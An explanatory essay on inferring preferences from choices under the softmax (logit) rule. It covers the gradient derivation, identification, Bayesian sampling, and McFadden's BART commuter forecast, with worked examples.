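# Why the differentiability of softmax choice makes it possible to infer utilities from choices by gradient methods

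## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often want to know how much a person values something, but they can usually observe only what the person does. They can see which brand a shopper buys, for example, but not how much she values each one. The standard approach represents the value of each option by a number, its *utility*, and adds a choice rule that predicts choices from utilities. The inverse problem is to find the utilities given some choices and an assumed rule. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give everyday reasons for wanting to solve it, such as using a person's past choices to decide which posts or photos a website should show them.

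*Social cognition*, a textbook chapter on how people work out one another's goals and preferences, gives an example in which Rue is offered a peach, an orange and an apple, and takes the peach. Most observers conclude that she likes peaches more than the other two. They can conclude this only because they assume that her choices are related to her preferences; if she picked with her eyes shut, they would learn nothing about her preferences from her choice. How much they can conclude, and how firmly, depends on exactly how they assume her preferences affect her choices.

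### Two choice rules

The simplest rule is that Rue always takes the option with the highest utility. An agent that follows this rule is a *hard-maximising agent*. If her utilities for peach, orange and apple are 2, 1 and 0, she takes the peach every time. She would do the same if they were 200, 1 and 0, or 1.001, 1 and 0, so her choices among these three fruits show which one she values most, but not by how much. If Rue takes the orange even once, that choice rules out every set of utilities in which the peach comes first, however many peaches she took before.

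Real people don't always choose the same option when they face the same choice. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022), a lecture handout, describes a common interpretation of this variation, in which people have a definite value for each option but choose the best one only with some probability, which depends on how far apart the values are. On this view, the frequency of each choice gives information about the gap in values that is lost under the hard-maximising rule. Mosteller and Nogee relied on this information in their experiments when they treated two lotteries as equally valuable to a subject who chose each of them half the time.

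The handout lists several models that fit this interpretation, and the *softmax rule* is one of them. It gives option i the probability

p(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j)

where u_i is the utility of option i and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The exponential turns every utility, negative ones included, into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Economists know the rule as the logit rule and physicists as the Boltzmann rule; its history runs through the work of Luce and McFadden. The number β, the *precision*, sets how strongly choices follow utilities. For Rue's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 the rule gives these probabilities:

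| Precision β | Peach | Orange | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At β = 0 the utilities have no effect and Rue picks at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability that she picks the best option goes to 1 (options that tie for best share this probability equally), and she becomes a hard-maximising agent. Notation varies between fields. Evans and colleagues write α for β and treat it as a noise parameter, while *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026) uses α for a "sensitivity", a measure of how consistently a person's choices track value. Other authors write λ, or use a temperature, which is 1/β.

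The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β(u_i − u_j)), so only differences in utility matter. Adding 10 to all three of Rue's utilities changes nothing in the table. At β = 1, an option with one more unit of utility than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, whether the two utilities are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

For inference, the important property of softmax is that the probability of each choice is a differentiable function of every utility, for any finite β. This is because the exponential function has no jumps or corners, and neither does a sum of exponentials or a ratio of such functions whose denominator is never zero. A slight change in a utility therefore changes the probability slightly, at a rate that an observer can calculate.

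### Likelihood, and how to climb it

To use that rate, the observer holds the observed choices fixed and varies the utilities in the choice rule. The probability that the rule gives to those choices, as a function of the unknown utilities, is the *likelihood*.

*Social cognition* works through two choices between bags of fruit, assuming that a bag's utility is the sum of the utilities of its fruits and with β in effect set to 1. Rue chooses a bag with a peach, an apple and an orange over a single banana. Jules chooses a single peach over a bag with an apple, an orange and a banana. If both give every fruit a utility of 1, Rue's choice has a probability of 0.881 and Jules's has a probability of 0.119. If both instead give peaches a utility of 4 and every other fruit a utility of 1, the probability of Rue's choice rises only slightly, to 0.993, while that of Jules's rises to 0.731. Jules gave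 up three fruits for one peach, so her choice is much stronger evidence of a taste for peaches.

Jules's choice can also be shown on a graph that plots the likelihood of what she did against the utility of a peach, from 0 to 6, with the other three fruits held at 1. Under the softmax rule, the likelihood rises smoothly from a low value. The curve is steepest at 3, where the peach is worth exactly as much as the other bag, and then levels off towards 1. If an observer whose current guess is 1 tries 1.1 instead, the likelihood rises from 0.119 to 0.130, so the observer should raise the guess.

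If Jules always picks the option with the highest utility, the likelihood is 0 for every guess below 3 and 1 for every guess above it. An observer who guesses 1 gets a likelihood of 0, and would get the same at 0.9 or 1.1. They know the guess is wrong, but nearby values don't show which way to move it or how far. At 3 the graph jumps, so it has no slope there. With many choices, the observer could count how many each guess predicts correctly. The graph of that count has many steps instead of one, but it is still flat between jumps.

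In practice observers maximize the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the likelihood. Both have their maximum in the same place, because the logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does. One reason to use the logarithm is that the likelihood of a series of separate choices is the product of their probabilities, which quickly becomes tiny. A thousand choices with a probability of one half each give a number around 10 to the power −301, near the limit of what ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. *Probabilistic models of behavior* builds such a sum, for choices between two options, in the statistical modelling program Stan. That example uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of softmax, but this curve is also smooth, so gradient methods can be used with it too.

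The logarithm also makes very small slopes usable. If Jules's precision is raised to 10, her graph looks almost like the stair. The probability of her choice is about two in a billion at a peach utility of 1 and about six in a billion at 1.1. Over the same step, the logarithm rises from −20 to −19, which a computer can easily detect. The logarithm stops helping only at infinite precision, where the probability is 0 on the whole lower tread and its logarithm is minus infinity.

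When there are several unknowns, such as one for each fruit, the log-likelihood has a slope in each of them, and the list of these slopes is the *gradient*. *Gradient ascent* starts from a guess, computes the gradient, moves each unknown a little in the direction of its slope (further where the slope is steeper), and repeats until the slopes are close to zero. Depending on the shape of the function, it may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest point. The function may also have no maximum. Jules's single choice becomes more probable with every increase in the value of a peach, so gradient ascent would keep increasing that value for ever. To prevent this, an observer needs other choices that favour a lower value, or else a *prior*, a statement of which utilities are plausible before any choice is seen. The prior in *Social cognition* is a bell curve for each fruit, with a mean of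 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Choices that lead to further choices

Picking a fruit is over in one step, but much behaviour is a chain of steps, each of which changes what the agent can do next. The usual model for this is a *Markov decision process*, a framework for decisions whose outcomes are, as Cafiero (2026), in *Markov decision process*, puts it, partly random and partly under the decision-maker's control. It has states (the squares of a grid, for an agent walking across it), actions (a move to a neighbouring square), probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each step, which plays the part of utility. A sensible agent cannot judge a move by its immediate reward alone. It needs the *action value*, written Q(s, a): the total reward it can expect from taking action a in state s and following a given way of acting afterwards. In the simplest agent that Evans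 and colleagues define, this is the reward now plus the expected action value of the next step,

Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′)]

where U is the reward and E an average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. A softmax agent then takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Inferring the rewards from the path that such an agent takes is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It is harder than the fruit problem because the reward on a distant square affects the present move only through Q, and any slope has to pass through the agent's planning on its way from one to the other. The phrase "a given way of acting afterwards" matters here. The agent in Evans and colleagues expects to go on choosing by softmax, whereas a grid model described in *Social cognition* plans as if every later move will be the best one and applies softmax only to the move at hand. The second kind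 of planning contains a maximum, and a maximum has kinks at the points where two moves tie.

### Two reasons for using softmax

In a footnote to chapter 3 of the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan note that a softmax agent's choice is differentiable in its utilities, which makes certain techniques for inferring utilities possible. They don't name the techniques. Their wording is also slightly loose, because the choice itself is discrete, such as a peach or an orange, and it is the probability of the choice that is differentiable.

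Researchers put softmax into models of people for two different reasons, which are easily confused. One is that people make mistakes. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews growing evidence that brains work with imprecise information and that many familiar biases result from this imprecision. A model in which nobody ever errs is wrong about such people. Softmax may also be wrong about them, because it treats errors as random, and Evans and colleagues argue that human errors are often systematic.

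The other reason is mathematical convenience. For Gao and Pavel (2017), the main attraction of softmax is its smoothness, which gives it a derivative everywhere. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists differentiability among the properties of an ideal softmax operator, along with the ability to approximate maximisation as closely as one likes. Both papers are mainly about the agent's own learning, where a program that chooses by a smooth rule can improve its behaviour by following a gradient. An observer can also follow a gradient to improve a guess about the agent's utilities.

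A model of choice can allow for errors without giving the observer a useful slope. Suppose that Jules takes the better bag nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the two at random. The probability that she takes the peach is then 0.05 whenever its utility is below 3 and 0.95 whenever it is above, so the graph is again a step, with its flat parts at different heights. A useful slope comes from mistakes becoming steadily rarer as the utility they lose increases. Softmax builds in this pattern, whether or not the person's choices follow it.

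The seven cases that follow, from a diner with two restaurants to reward models for language models, test how widely the second reason applies. Utilities can also be inferred without gradients, so "possible" in the footnote does not mean "necessary". An observer of a hard-maximising agent can write each choice as an inequality (the chosen bag is worth at least as much as the other) and look for utilities that satisfy all of them. Observers of softmax agents don't always use gradients either. *Social cognition* estimates the probability of each choice across the population by drawing 2,000 random sets of utilities from the prior and averaging, which gives 0.971 for Rue's choice and 0.028 for Jules's. Evans and colleagues lay a grid over the possible values of the utilities and the other continuous unknowns, and compute the probability of the observed actions at every point. Their method can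 also handle unknowns that have no gradient, such as whether the agent foresees its own future lapses.

A grid search becomes too large as the number of fruits grows. Ten candidate values for each of four fruits make 10,000 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With twenty fruits there are 10^20 combinations, but the gradient has only twenty numbers, one for each fruit.

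## A diner and two restaurants: the gradient worked out by hand

The footnote about differentiability accompanies an example in which Tom chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant. He cares only about how good his meal is. A bad meal has a utility of −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The restaurants serve these meals with different probabilities.

| | Bad (−10) | Good (6) | Spectacular (8) | Expected utility |
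|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

The *expected utility* in the last column is the average of the three utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Italian restaurant serves four times as many spectacular meals as the French one, but also four times as many bad ones, and Tom loses far more from a bad meal than he gains from a spectacular one. The French restaurant's expected utility is therefore higher by 2.1. If Tom follows the softmax rule with a precision of 1, he goes there with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.1)), or 0.89.

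An observer sees only where Tom eats. Suppose that over ten evenings he goes to the French restaurant eight times and the Italian one twice. This record is ordinary for him, since he would eat eight or fewer French dinners in about three out of ten ten-evening runs. The observer wants to infer Tom's utilities from these dinners, and at first treats the expected utility of each restaurant as a single unknown.

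### The slope of a choice probability

The observer first needs to know how Tom's probabilities respond to a small change in a utility. It helps to start from the logarithm of the softmax rule, because this turns the ratio into a difference:

log p_i = βu_i − log Σ_k exp(βu_k)

Now let the utility of one option, j, change slightly. The first term changes at the rate β if j is the same option as i, and otherwise does not change. The second term changes at the rate β exp(βu_j) / Σ_k exp(βu_k), which is β times the probability of option j. So

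∂ log p_i / ∂u_j = β(1[i = j] − p_j)

where 1[i = j] equals 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. The slope of the logarithm of a quantity is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so multiplying by p_i gives the slope of the probability:

∂p_i / ∂u_j = βp_i(1[i = j] − p_j)

*Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021), a paper on training classifiers, contains the same expression with β set to 1.

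For the French restaurant the formula gives 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.097. If its expected utility rises by 0.1, Tom's probability of going there rises by about 0.01, from 0.89 to 0.90. His probability of going to the Italian restaurant falls by the same amount, since the two must add up to 1.

### Observed dinners minus expected dinners

Suppose that Tom eats N dinners, n_j of them at restaurant j. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, L = Σ_j n_j log p_j, and its slope is the sum of the slopes just derived:

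∂L / ∂u_j = Σ_i n_i β(1[i = j] − p_j) = β(n_j − Np_j)

Here n_j is the number of dinners Tom ate at restaurant j, and Np_j is the number the softmax rule predicts from the observer's current guess. If the predicted number of French dinners is too low, the slope for the French restaurant is positive and the observer should raise its guessed utility, whereas the observer should lower that guessed utility if the number is too high. At the maximum, the predicted numbers equal the observed ones.

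Since only the difference in utility matters, the observer can set the Italian restaurant's utility to 0 and vary d, the French restaurant's utility. With β at 1, the slope in d is 8 − 10p, where p is the probability of a French dinner. If the first guess for d is 0, the rule predicts five French dinners, so the slope is 3. Gradient ascent multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.4, and adds the result to the guess.

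| Step | Guess for d | Predicted French dinners | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 7.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 7.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 7.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 7.99 | 0.01 |

The guesses approach ln 4, or 1.386, the difference at which Tom eats French with probability 0.8. In a problem this small, the observer could have solved for that number directly. It is lower than Tom's true difference of 2.1 because he happened to eat Italian at two of the ten dinners, while his long-run average is about 1.1 in ten.

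With a step size of 0.4, each step near the maximum removes almost two thirds of the remaining error. With a step size above 1.25, the guess would jump back and forth across the maximum without settling. *Newton's method* doesn't require choosing a step size, because it moves the guess by the slope divided by the curvature, the rate at which the slope falls. Its first three guesses are 1.20, 1.377 and 1.3863, the last of which is correct to three decimal places.

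### Why there is only one maximum

To find the curvature, the observer differentiates the gradient once more. The observed count n_j does not depend on the utilities, so only the predicted count contributes:

∂²L / ∂u_j ∂u_k = −β²Np_j(1[j = k] − p_k)

For Tom's single difference d, this becomes −β²Np(1 − p), which is negative at every value of d. It is −2.5 at the first guess and −1.6 at the maximum. The slope therefore falls as d increases and can cross zero only once. The log-likelihood is *concave*, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the highest one.

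The same holds for any number of options. Suppose that the observer changes all the utilities at once, at rates w_1, w_2 and so on. The curvature along that path is

−β²N [Σ_j p_j w_j² − (Σ_j p_j w_j)²]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the rates, weighted by the choice probabilities, so it is never negative. It is zero only if all the rates are equal, in which case every utility rises by the same amount and no probability changes. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) lists this among the standard properties of softmax.

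The concavity can also be seen by writing the log-likelihood as βΣ_j n_j u_j − N log Σ_k exp(βu_k). Where Tom ate affects only the first term, which is linear in the utilities and so has no curvature. All the curvature comes from the second term, so at any given guess of the utilities it is the same wherever he ate. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the second derivatives do not depend on the observed responses, and that concavity makes it possible to write efficient programs for finding the estimate. His result covers utilities that are linear in the unknowns, such as a sum of attributes with unknown weights. To get a single best answer, the observer must also remove any direction in which the utilities can change without changing the probabilities, as Tom's observer did by holding the Italian restaurant's utility at 0.

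The curvature also measures how precisely ten dinners can determine the difference in utility. In large samples, the standard error of an estimate is about one over the square root of the curvature's absolute value. For Tom's ten dinners this is 0.79, and the true difference of 2.1 is less than one standard error above the estimate.

### The same dinners from a hard-maximising Tom

Suppose the observer instead assumes that Tom always goes to the better restaurant. If d is positive, every French dinner has probability 1 and every Italian dinner has probability 0, so the two Italian dinners make the probability of the whole record 0. If d is negative, the eight French dinners make it 0. No strict ranking of the two restaurants can therefore produce Tom's record, whatever the sizes of the utilities.

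The one exception is an exact tie, at d = 0. If Tom tosses a coin whenever the restaurants are equally good, any particular sequence of ten dinners has a probability of 1/1024 at that point, and the likelihood is zero everywhere else. An observer who took d = 0 as the estimate would conclude that Tom values the restaurants exactly equally, although he went to one four times as often as the other. Gradient ascent would not find the point, because the likelihood is flat on both sides of it.

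Ten French dinners out of ten have a probability of 1 for every positive d and 0 for every negative d. This is the same step as in the graph of Jules's single choice, so the observer learns which restaurant Tom prefers but not by how much, and has no slope to follow. (Under softmax the estimate from such a record runs to infinity, as it did for Jules, a problem that comes back with reward models.)

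The record with eight French dinners is the more serious case for anyone who analyses real choices. *Probabilistic models of behavior* notes that a Bayesian observer has no posterior to simulate when the likelihood is zero.

### What unlimited dinners would determine

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited choice data would determine it under the assumed model. If Tom ate at these two restaurants forever, the observer would learn the exact probability of a French dinner, 0.891, and could calculate ln(0.891/0.109) = 2.1. This is βd, the precision times the difference in utility, and the dinners identify only this product.

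The diner's choices do not identify the level of the utilities, because adding the same amount to both restaurants' utilities changes no probability. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) expresses this by showing that multiplying the matrix of softmax slopes by a vector of ones gives zero. The code that plots softmax probabilities in *Probabilistic models of behavior* uses this property. It subtracts the largest value from every value before taking exponentials, which avoids enormous numbers without changing the probabilities.

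The dinners do not identify the scale of the utilities either. A difference of 2.1 with a precision of 1 gives the same probabilities as a difference of 1.05 with a precision of 2. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains that it is common to set the precision to 1 and estimate the utilities in the resulting units. He warns that the precision still exists even when it is not identified, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular context. For example, if Tom chose more carefully on his wedding anniversary, his probabilities would change even though his tastes had not, and utilities estimated from ordinary evenings would mispredict his choices.

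An observer who already knows the utilities can estimate the precision, β, instead. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a tutorial page, estimates it from 44 of Tom's dinners, 41 of them French. It fixes the utilities of the meals at −10, 6 and 8 and allows any precision between 0 and 5. The likelihood is highest where 2.1β equals ln(41/3), which gives a precision of about 1.25. If the observer ranked the restaurants in the wrong order, the best-fitting precision would be 0, because any positive precision would make the restaurant Tom rarely chose the more probable choice.

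The problem grows when the observer wants the utilities of the meals. The table of probabilities gives

d = 0.30 × good − 0.15 × bad − 0.15 × spectacular

Subtracting the French restaurant's expected utility from the Italian one's gives 0.15 × bad − 0.30 × good + 0.15 × spectacular, and subtracting in the other order reverses the signs. The French restaurant's advantage is therefore 0.30 times the amount by which the utility of a good meal exceeds the midpoint between a bad and a spectacular one. For Tom the midpoint is −1 and a good meal is 7 above it, so the advantage is 2.1. Utilities of 0, 7 and 0 for bad, good and spectacular meals would also give 2.1, and so the same choice probabilities, but they describe someone who likes a spectacular meal no better than a bad one.

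Gradient ascent does not reveal this. Bierlaire's *Maximum likelihood estimation* gives a general form of the gradient, in which the observer multiplies the observed-minus-expected count for each option by the slope of that option's utility with respect to the unknown. For Tom, the gradient's components for bad, good and spectacular meals are −0.15, 0.30 and −0.15 times the same number, 8 − 10p, so every step changes the three utilities in the same proportions. An observer who starts with all three at 0 ends at −1.54, 3.08 and −1.54. One who starts from Tom's true utilities ends at about −9.2, 4.4 and 8.8. Both answers fit eight dinners in ten perfectly, and they differ only because of the starting point.

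More dinners at the same restaurants would not help, and a third restaurant would help only if it served a suitable mixture of meals. One that served only good meals would add no information about the utilities, because comparing it with either of the others involves the same combination of utilities again. A restaurant that served good meals with probability 0.6 and spectacular ones with probability 0.4 would differ from the Italian one only in replacing bad meals with spectacular ones, so Tom's choices between those two would identify β times the utility gap between spectacular and bad meals.

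A tutorial called *Ultimatum Game* has a similar gap in its data. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The tutorial models the second player as a softmax agent who likes money, dislikes getting less than the other player and dislikes getting more. The strength of each preference can lie between 0 and 1 and starts with an average of 0.5. After the player accepts four offers of 30%, the estimate for money rises to 0.78 and the estimate for the dislike of getting less falls to 0.14. The likelihood is smooth in all three preferences, but nobody offered the player more than half, so its slope with respect to the dislike of getting more is zero everywhere and that estimate stays at 0.500.

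### When Tom hardly ever makes a mistake

The softmax rule gives a slope at every finite precision, but the slope can be too small to be useful. At Tom's true difference of 2.1, the slope of his probability in d is 0.097 when β is 1 and about 8 × 10⁻⁹ when β is 10. When β is 10, he already goes to the French restaurant practically every evening, so making it slightly better has almost no effect on what he does.

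The slope also has an upper limit. Gao and Pavel prove that the probabilities move by at most β times the distance the utilities move. For a precision of 1, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) halves this limit. Tom's probability changes fastest at a tie, where its slope with respect to d is β/4. Raising the precision from 1 to 10 therefore increases the slope at the tie from 0.25 to 2.5, but reduces it to nearly zero at d = 2.1.

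The log-likelihood keeps a usable slope for a surprising choice, as it did for Jules at a precision of 10, because the slope of log p does not contain the factor p. With a precision of 10 and a utility difference of 2.1, the slope is almost exactly −10 for an Italian dinner but only 8 × 10⁻⁹ for a French one. If this guess is roughly right, Tom eats Italian only about once in 1.3 billion dinners, so nearly every observed dinner is French and adds almost nothing to the gradient.

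If the observer knows the precision β, the curvature gives the number of dinners needed to estimate the utility difference with a standard error of 0.2. This is about 260 dinners if β is 1, but about 330 million if β is 10. Very noisy choices are poor evidence too. If β is 0.1, Tom chooses almost at random, and the observer needs about 10,000 dinners. For a difference of 2.1, each dinner is most informative when β is about 1.14. An observer who can choose the options can learn more from a very precise agent by offering two that are nearly equal in utility.

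### One participant's investments

*Probabilistic models of behavior* applies the softmax rule to a real person, using data from an experiment by Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018). The participant divided tokens between two assets, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The experiment used 22 budgets, which varied in how much each asset paid per token.

The model gives a payout of x a utility of x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r measures risk aversion. A person with an r of 0 cares only about the average payout, and one with a higher r prefers to spread the money more evenly. For a given r, the program computes the expected utilities of 20 possible divisions of each budget and turns them into probabilities with the softmax rule. It then adds up the log-probabilities of the divisions nearest to those the participant chose.

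Bierlaire's general gradient also applies here, with each division weighted by the derivative of its expected utility with respect to r. Unlike in Tom's case, McFadden's proof of concavity does not cover the model, because r appears in an exponent. The precision can now be identified along with r, because the utility formula has no free multiplier that could offset a change in precision.

The fit gives r a mean of 0.62, with 95% of its probability between 0.48 and 0.79. If a budget could buy a payout of 80 from one asset or 20 from the other, the best division at an r of 0.62 yields 9.4 times as much from the cheaper asset as from the more expensive one. This ratio would be about 18 at the lower end of the range and 5.7 at the upper end. The precision is much less certain, with a mean of 19.5 and a range from 5.6 to 37.8. The chapter also fits a different smooth model, in which the participant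 aims for the best division and misses it by a normally distributed amount. The mean of r is then 0.64, so the estimate of this participant's risk aversion hardly depends on which of the two models is used.

### Drawing from a posterior with the gradient

These ranges come from 4,000 draws from the *posterior*, the distribution that combines the prior with the likelihood. The program Stan produces such draws by *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. Like gradient ascent, this method uses the gradient, but it moves among possible parameter values instead of seeking the maximum, and it spends more time where the posterior is higher.

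Tom's dinners have only one unknown, d, so we can work through the method by hand. Let the prior for d be a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and let β be 1. The slope of the log-posterior is the slope of the log-likelihood, 8 − 10p, plus the slope of the log-prior, −d/4. The log-likelihood peaks at d = 1.39, and adding the log-prior moves the peak down to 1.21.

Now imagine the graph of the log-posterior turned upside down, so that the hill becomes a valley, with a marble resting at the current value of d. The sampler gives the marble a push of random strength, lets it roll without friction for a while and proposes the place where it ends up as the next draw. To simulate the rolling, the sampler repeats a short cycle:

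1. It changes the marble's speed by half the step length times the slope at its present position.
2. It moves the marble by the step length times its new speed.
3. It changes the speed again by half the step length times the slope at the new position.

Suppose the marble starts at 0 with a speed of 0.5, and the step length is 0.3. Over five cycles it moves to 0.29, 0.77, 1.34, 1.89 and 2.34. It gains speed until it passes the bottom of the valley, near 1.21, then slows as it climbs the other side.

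A real marble without friction would keep its total energy, which is its height plus half the square of its speed. The simulated marble moves in finite steps, so its energy drifts slightly, here from 7.06 to 7.03. This drift determines whether the sampler accepts the proposal. If the energy has fallen or stayed the same, the sampler always accepts. If the energy has risen by Δ, it accepts with probability exp(−Δ) and otherwise records the old value again. It then gives the marble a new random push. Because of this acceptance rule, the draws match the posterior in the long run despite the simulation's errors.

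Samplers that do not use the gradient propose a random jump and then accept or reject it. This works well with one unknown, but with hundreds, almost every large jump lands somewhere improbable, so the sampler has to take tiny steps and needs a very long time to cover the distribution. A sampler that uses the gradient follows a path that bends back towards probable values, so it can travel a long way and still end somewhere it will accept. Stan computes the gradient automatically from the formula for the log-posterior, and it also tunes the step length and sets the length of each path.

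If Tom always chose the restaurant with the higher utility and ate French ten times out of ten, the likelihood would contribute nothing to the gradient. Only the prior would bend the sampler's path, which would enter the region of negative utility differences without slowing down. The posterior is zero there, so the sampler would have to reject the proposal.

Softmax Tom does not need a sampler either. An observer could compute the prior times the likelihood at 1,001 values of d between −5 and 5, then divide each result by their sum to get the posterior. *Ultimatum Game* enumerates its three preferences this way, with five values for each, or 125 combinations. A grid would even work for the investor, whose model has only two unknowns. But the experiment had about two hundred participants, and an economist may want to fit them all together, so that the whole group's choices help estimate each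 member's risk aversion. With a separate r and precision for every participant, that model has more than 400 unknowns.

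## Commuters choosing between car, bus and train: where the softmax rule comes from

In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the economist Daniel McFadden to help with her thesis on how the California highway department chose freeway routes. She needed a formula for the probability of each route, given its cost, its length and the parkland it would take. McFadden (2001) tells the story in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture. He adapted a formula from psychology and wrote a computer program to fit it, but Cottingham finished her thesis before the program worked. A few years later he used the same formula to forecast how many people in the San Francisco Bay Area would ride a new railway.

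The formula came from R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom of 1959 is a condition on ratios. If a person is twice as likely to take the bus as the train when these are the only options, the axiom requires her to remain twice as likely when she could also drive. To see what follows, give the bus a weight of 1, and give every other option a weight equal to the odds of her choosing it over the bus. The axiom keeps these odds the same whatever else is on offer, so her probabilities must always be proportional to the weights:

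p(i) = w_i / Σ_j w_j

Writing each weight as exp(βu_i) turns this into the softmax rule. Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so this step adds no assumption. McFadden extended the rule by making u_i depend on things an observer can measure, such as cost and travel time.

### A forecast for a new railway

Around 1970 most transport planners used gravity models, in which the number of trips between two parts of a city grows with their size and falls with the travel time between them. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) objects that such a model is of little use to a planner who wants to reroute a bus line or open a railway. His team instead surveyed individual commuters about their journeys in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed people again in 1975, when Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was running.

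The model was the *conditional logit*, which is the softmax rule with each option's utility written as a weighted sum of its attributes, where the weights are unknown. McFadden (1972) set it out in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which he published in 1974. Kenneth Train, a member of the project, reports one set of weights in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977). He used data on 771 people who travelled to work before BART was available to them. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one.

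Train estimated 22 weights by maximum likelihood. Each extra minute of walking in a round trip lowers an option's utility by 0.0689, so adding ten minutes of walking to the bus trip halves the odds of taking the bus rather than the car. The weight on cost, measured in minutes of the commuter's pay, is −0.0284. The ratio of the two weights is 2.43, so commuters disliked a minute of walking as much as losing 2.43 minutes' pay. The precision β multiplies both weights and cancels out of the ratio, so the choices identify this trade-off even though they do not identify the scale of the utilities.

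With all the weights at zero, the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each commuter's actual choice. At the best-fitting weights, the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.46. It would be 0.33 for a model based only on how many people used each option.

The fitted model reproduces the four totals of 429, 178, 134 and 30 exactly, but this is no evidence in its favour. It has a separate constant for every option but one, and at the maximum the predicted counts must equal the observed ones, as they did for Tom's dinners. A railway that nobody in the sample had used was a much harder test. To forecast its share, the researchers worked out what the trip by BART would involve for each commuter, added it to the softmax formula as a further option, and summed the resulting probabilities over the sample. McFadden's Nobel lecture compares the forecast with the choices of 631 people in 1975:

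| Way of getting to work | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Shared car | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. An earlier forecast by BART was also far too high. BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016), but had 131,400. McFadden admits to some luck, since the standard error of his 6.3% forecast was 2.5 percentage points.

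Train's figures suggest that there was more than luck involved. He splits BART into three options, according to how people reached the station.

| Way of reaching BART | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.53 | 0.63 |
| By bus | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| By car | 3.94 | 5.20 |
| All three | 12.29 | 6.77 |

Only four people in Train's sample walked to BART, while the model predicted about 48. Those four were 0.63% of the sample, which implies a total of about 635, four more than McFadden's 631. Without them, Train's shares for the other options give exactly the counts in McFadden's table. The 6.3% forecast therefore appears to leave out people walking to the station, the group for which the model did worst. With them included, the forecast is closer to the official 15% than to what happened. McFadden wrote in 2002 that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because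 it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

The estimated weights did better than the forecast. McCarthy (1982), in *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, compared models fitted before and after BART opened. He found that the earlier weights still applied and that the earlier model predicted fairly well once he had updated it to include BART.

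### Exact maximisers with partly hidden tastes

Luce and other psychologists treated choice itself as random. In McFadden's *random-utility model*, commuters always take the option with the highest utility, and the randomness comes from what the observer doesn't know about them. The background paper on the economics prize from the Nobel Prize (2018) website draws this contrast. Both approaches lead to the same formula.

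Let a commuter's utility for option i be u_i + ε_i. The observer can calculate u_i from costs and times, while ε_i covers whatever the survey missed, such as a dislike of crowds or an office next to the station. The observer treats each ε_i as an independent draw from a *Gumbel distribution*, for which P(ε_i ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)). Its density is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and its standard deviation is about 1.28/β.

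Suppose for a moment that the observer knows that ε_i equals x. Option i is then the best if every other ε_j is below x + u_i − u_j. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is a product with one factor for each other option:

Π_{j≠i} exp(−exp(−β(x + u_i − u_j)))

In fact the observer does not know x, and has to average this product over all its possible values. The density of x is β exp(−βx) exp(−exp(−βx)). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the average is

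p_i = ∫ β exp(−βx) exp(−S exp(−βx)) dx, where S = Σ_j exp(β(u_j − u_i))

The sum S runs over all the options, including i, whose term is 1. Substituting t = exp(−βx) turns the integral into ∫₀^∞ exp(−St) dt, which equals 1/S. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(βu_i) gives exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j), the softmax rule.

Anthony Marley had already shown that Gumbel noise leads to Luce's formula. McFadden proved the converse, that only Gumbel noise leads to the formula if the noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution.

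In this derivation, β depends on how much the observer fails to see. If the survey had also asked about crowds and the location of the office, ε_i would cover less and β would be higher. As β goes to infinity, the observer sees everything and can predict each commuter's choice with certainty.

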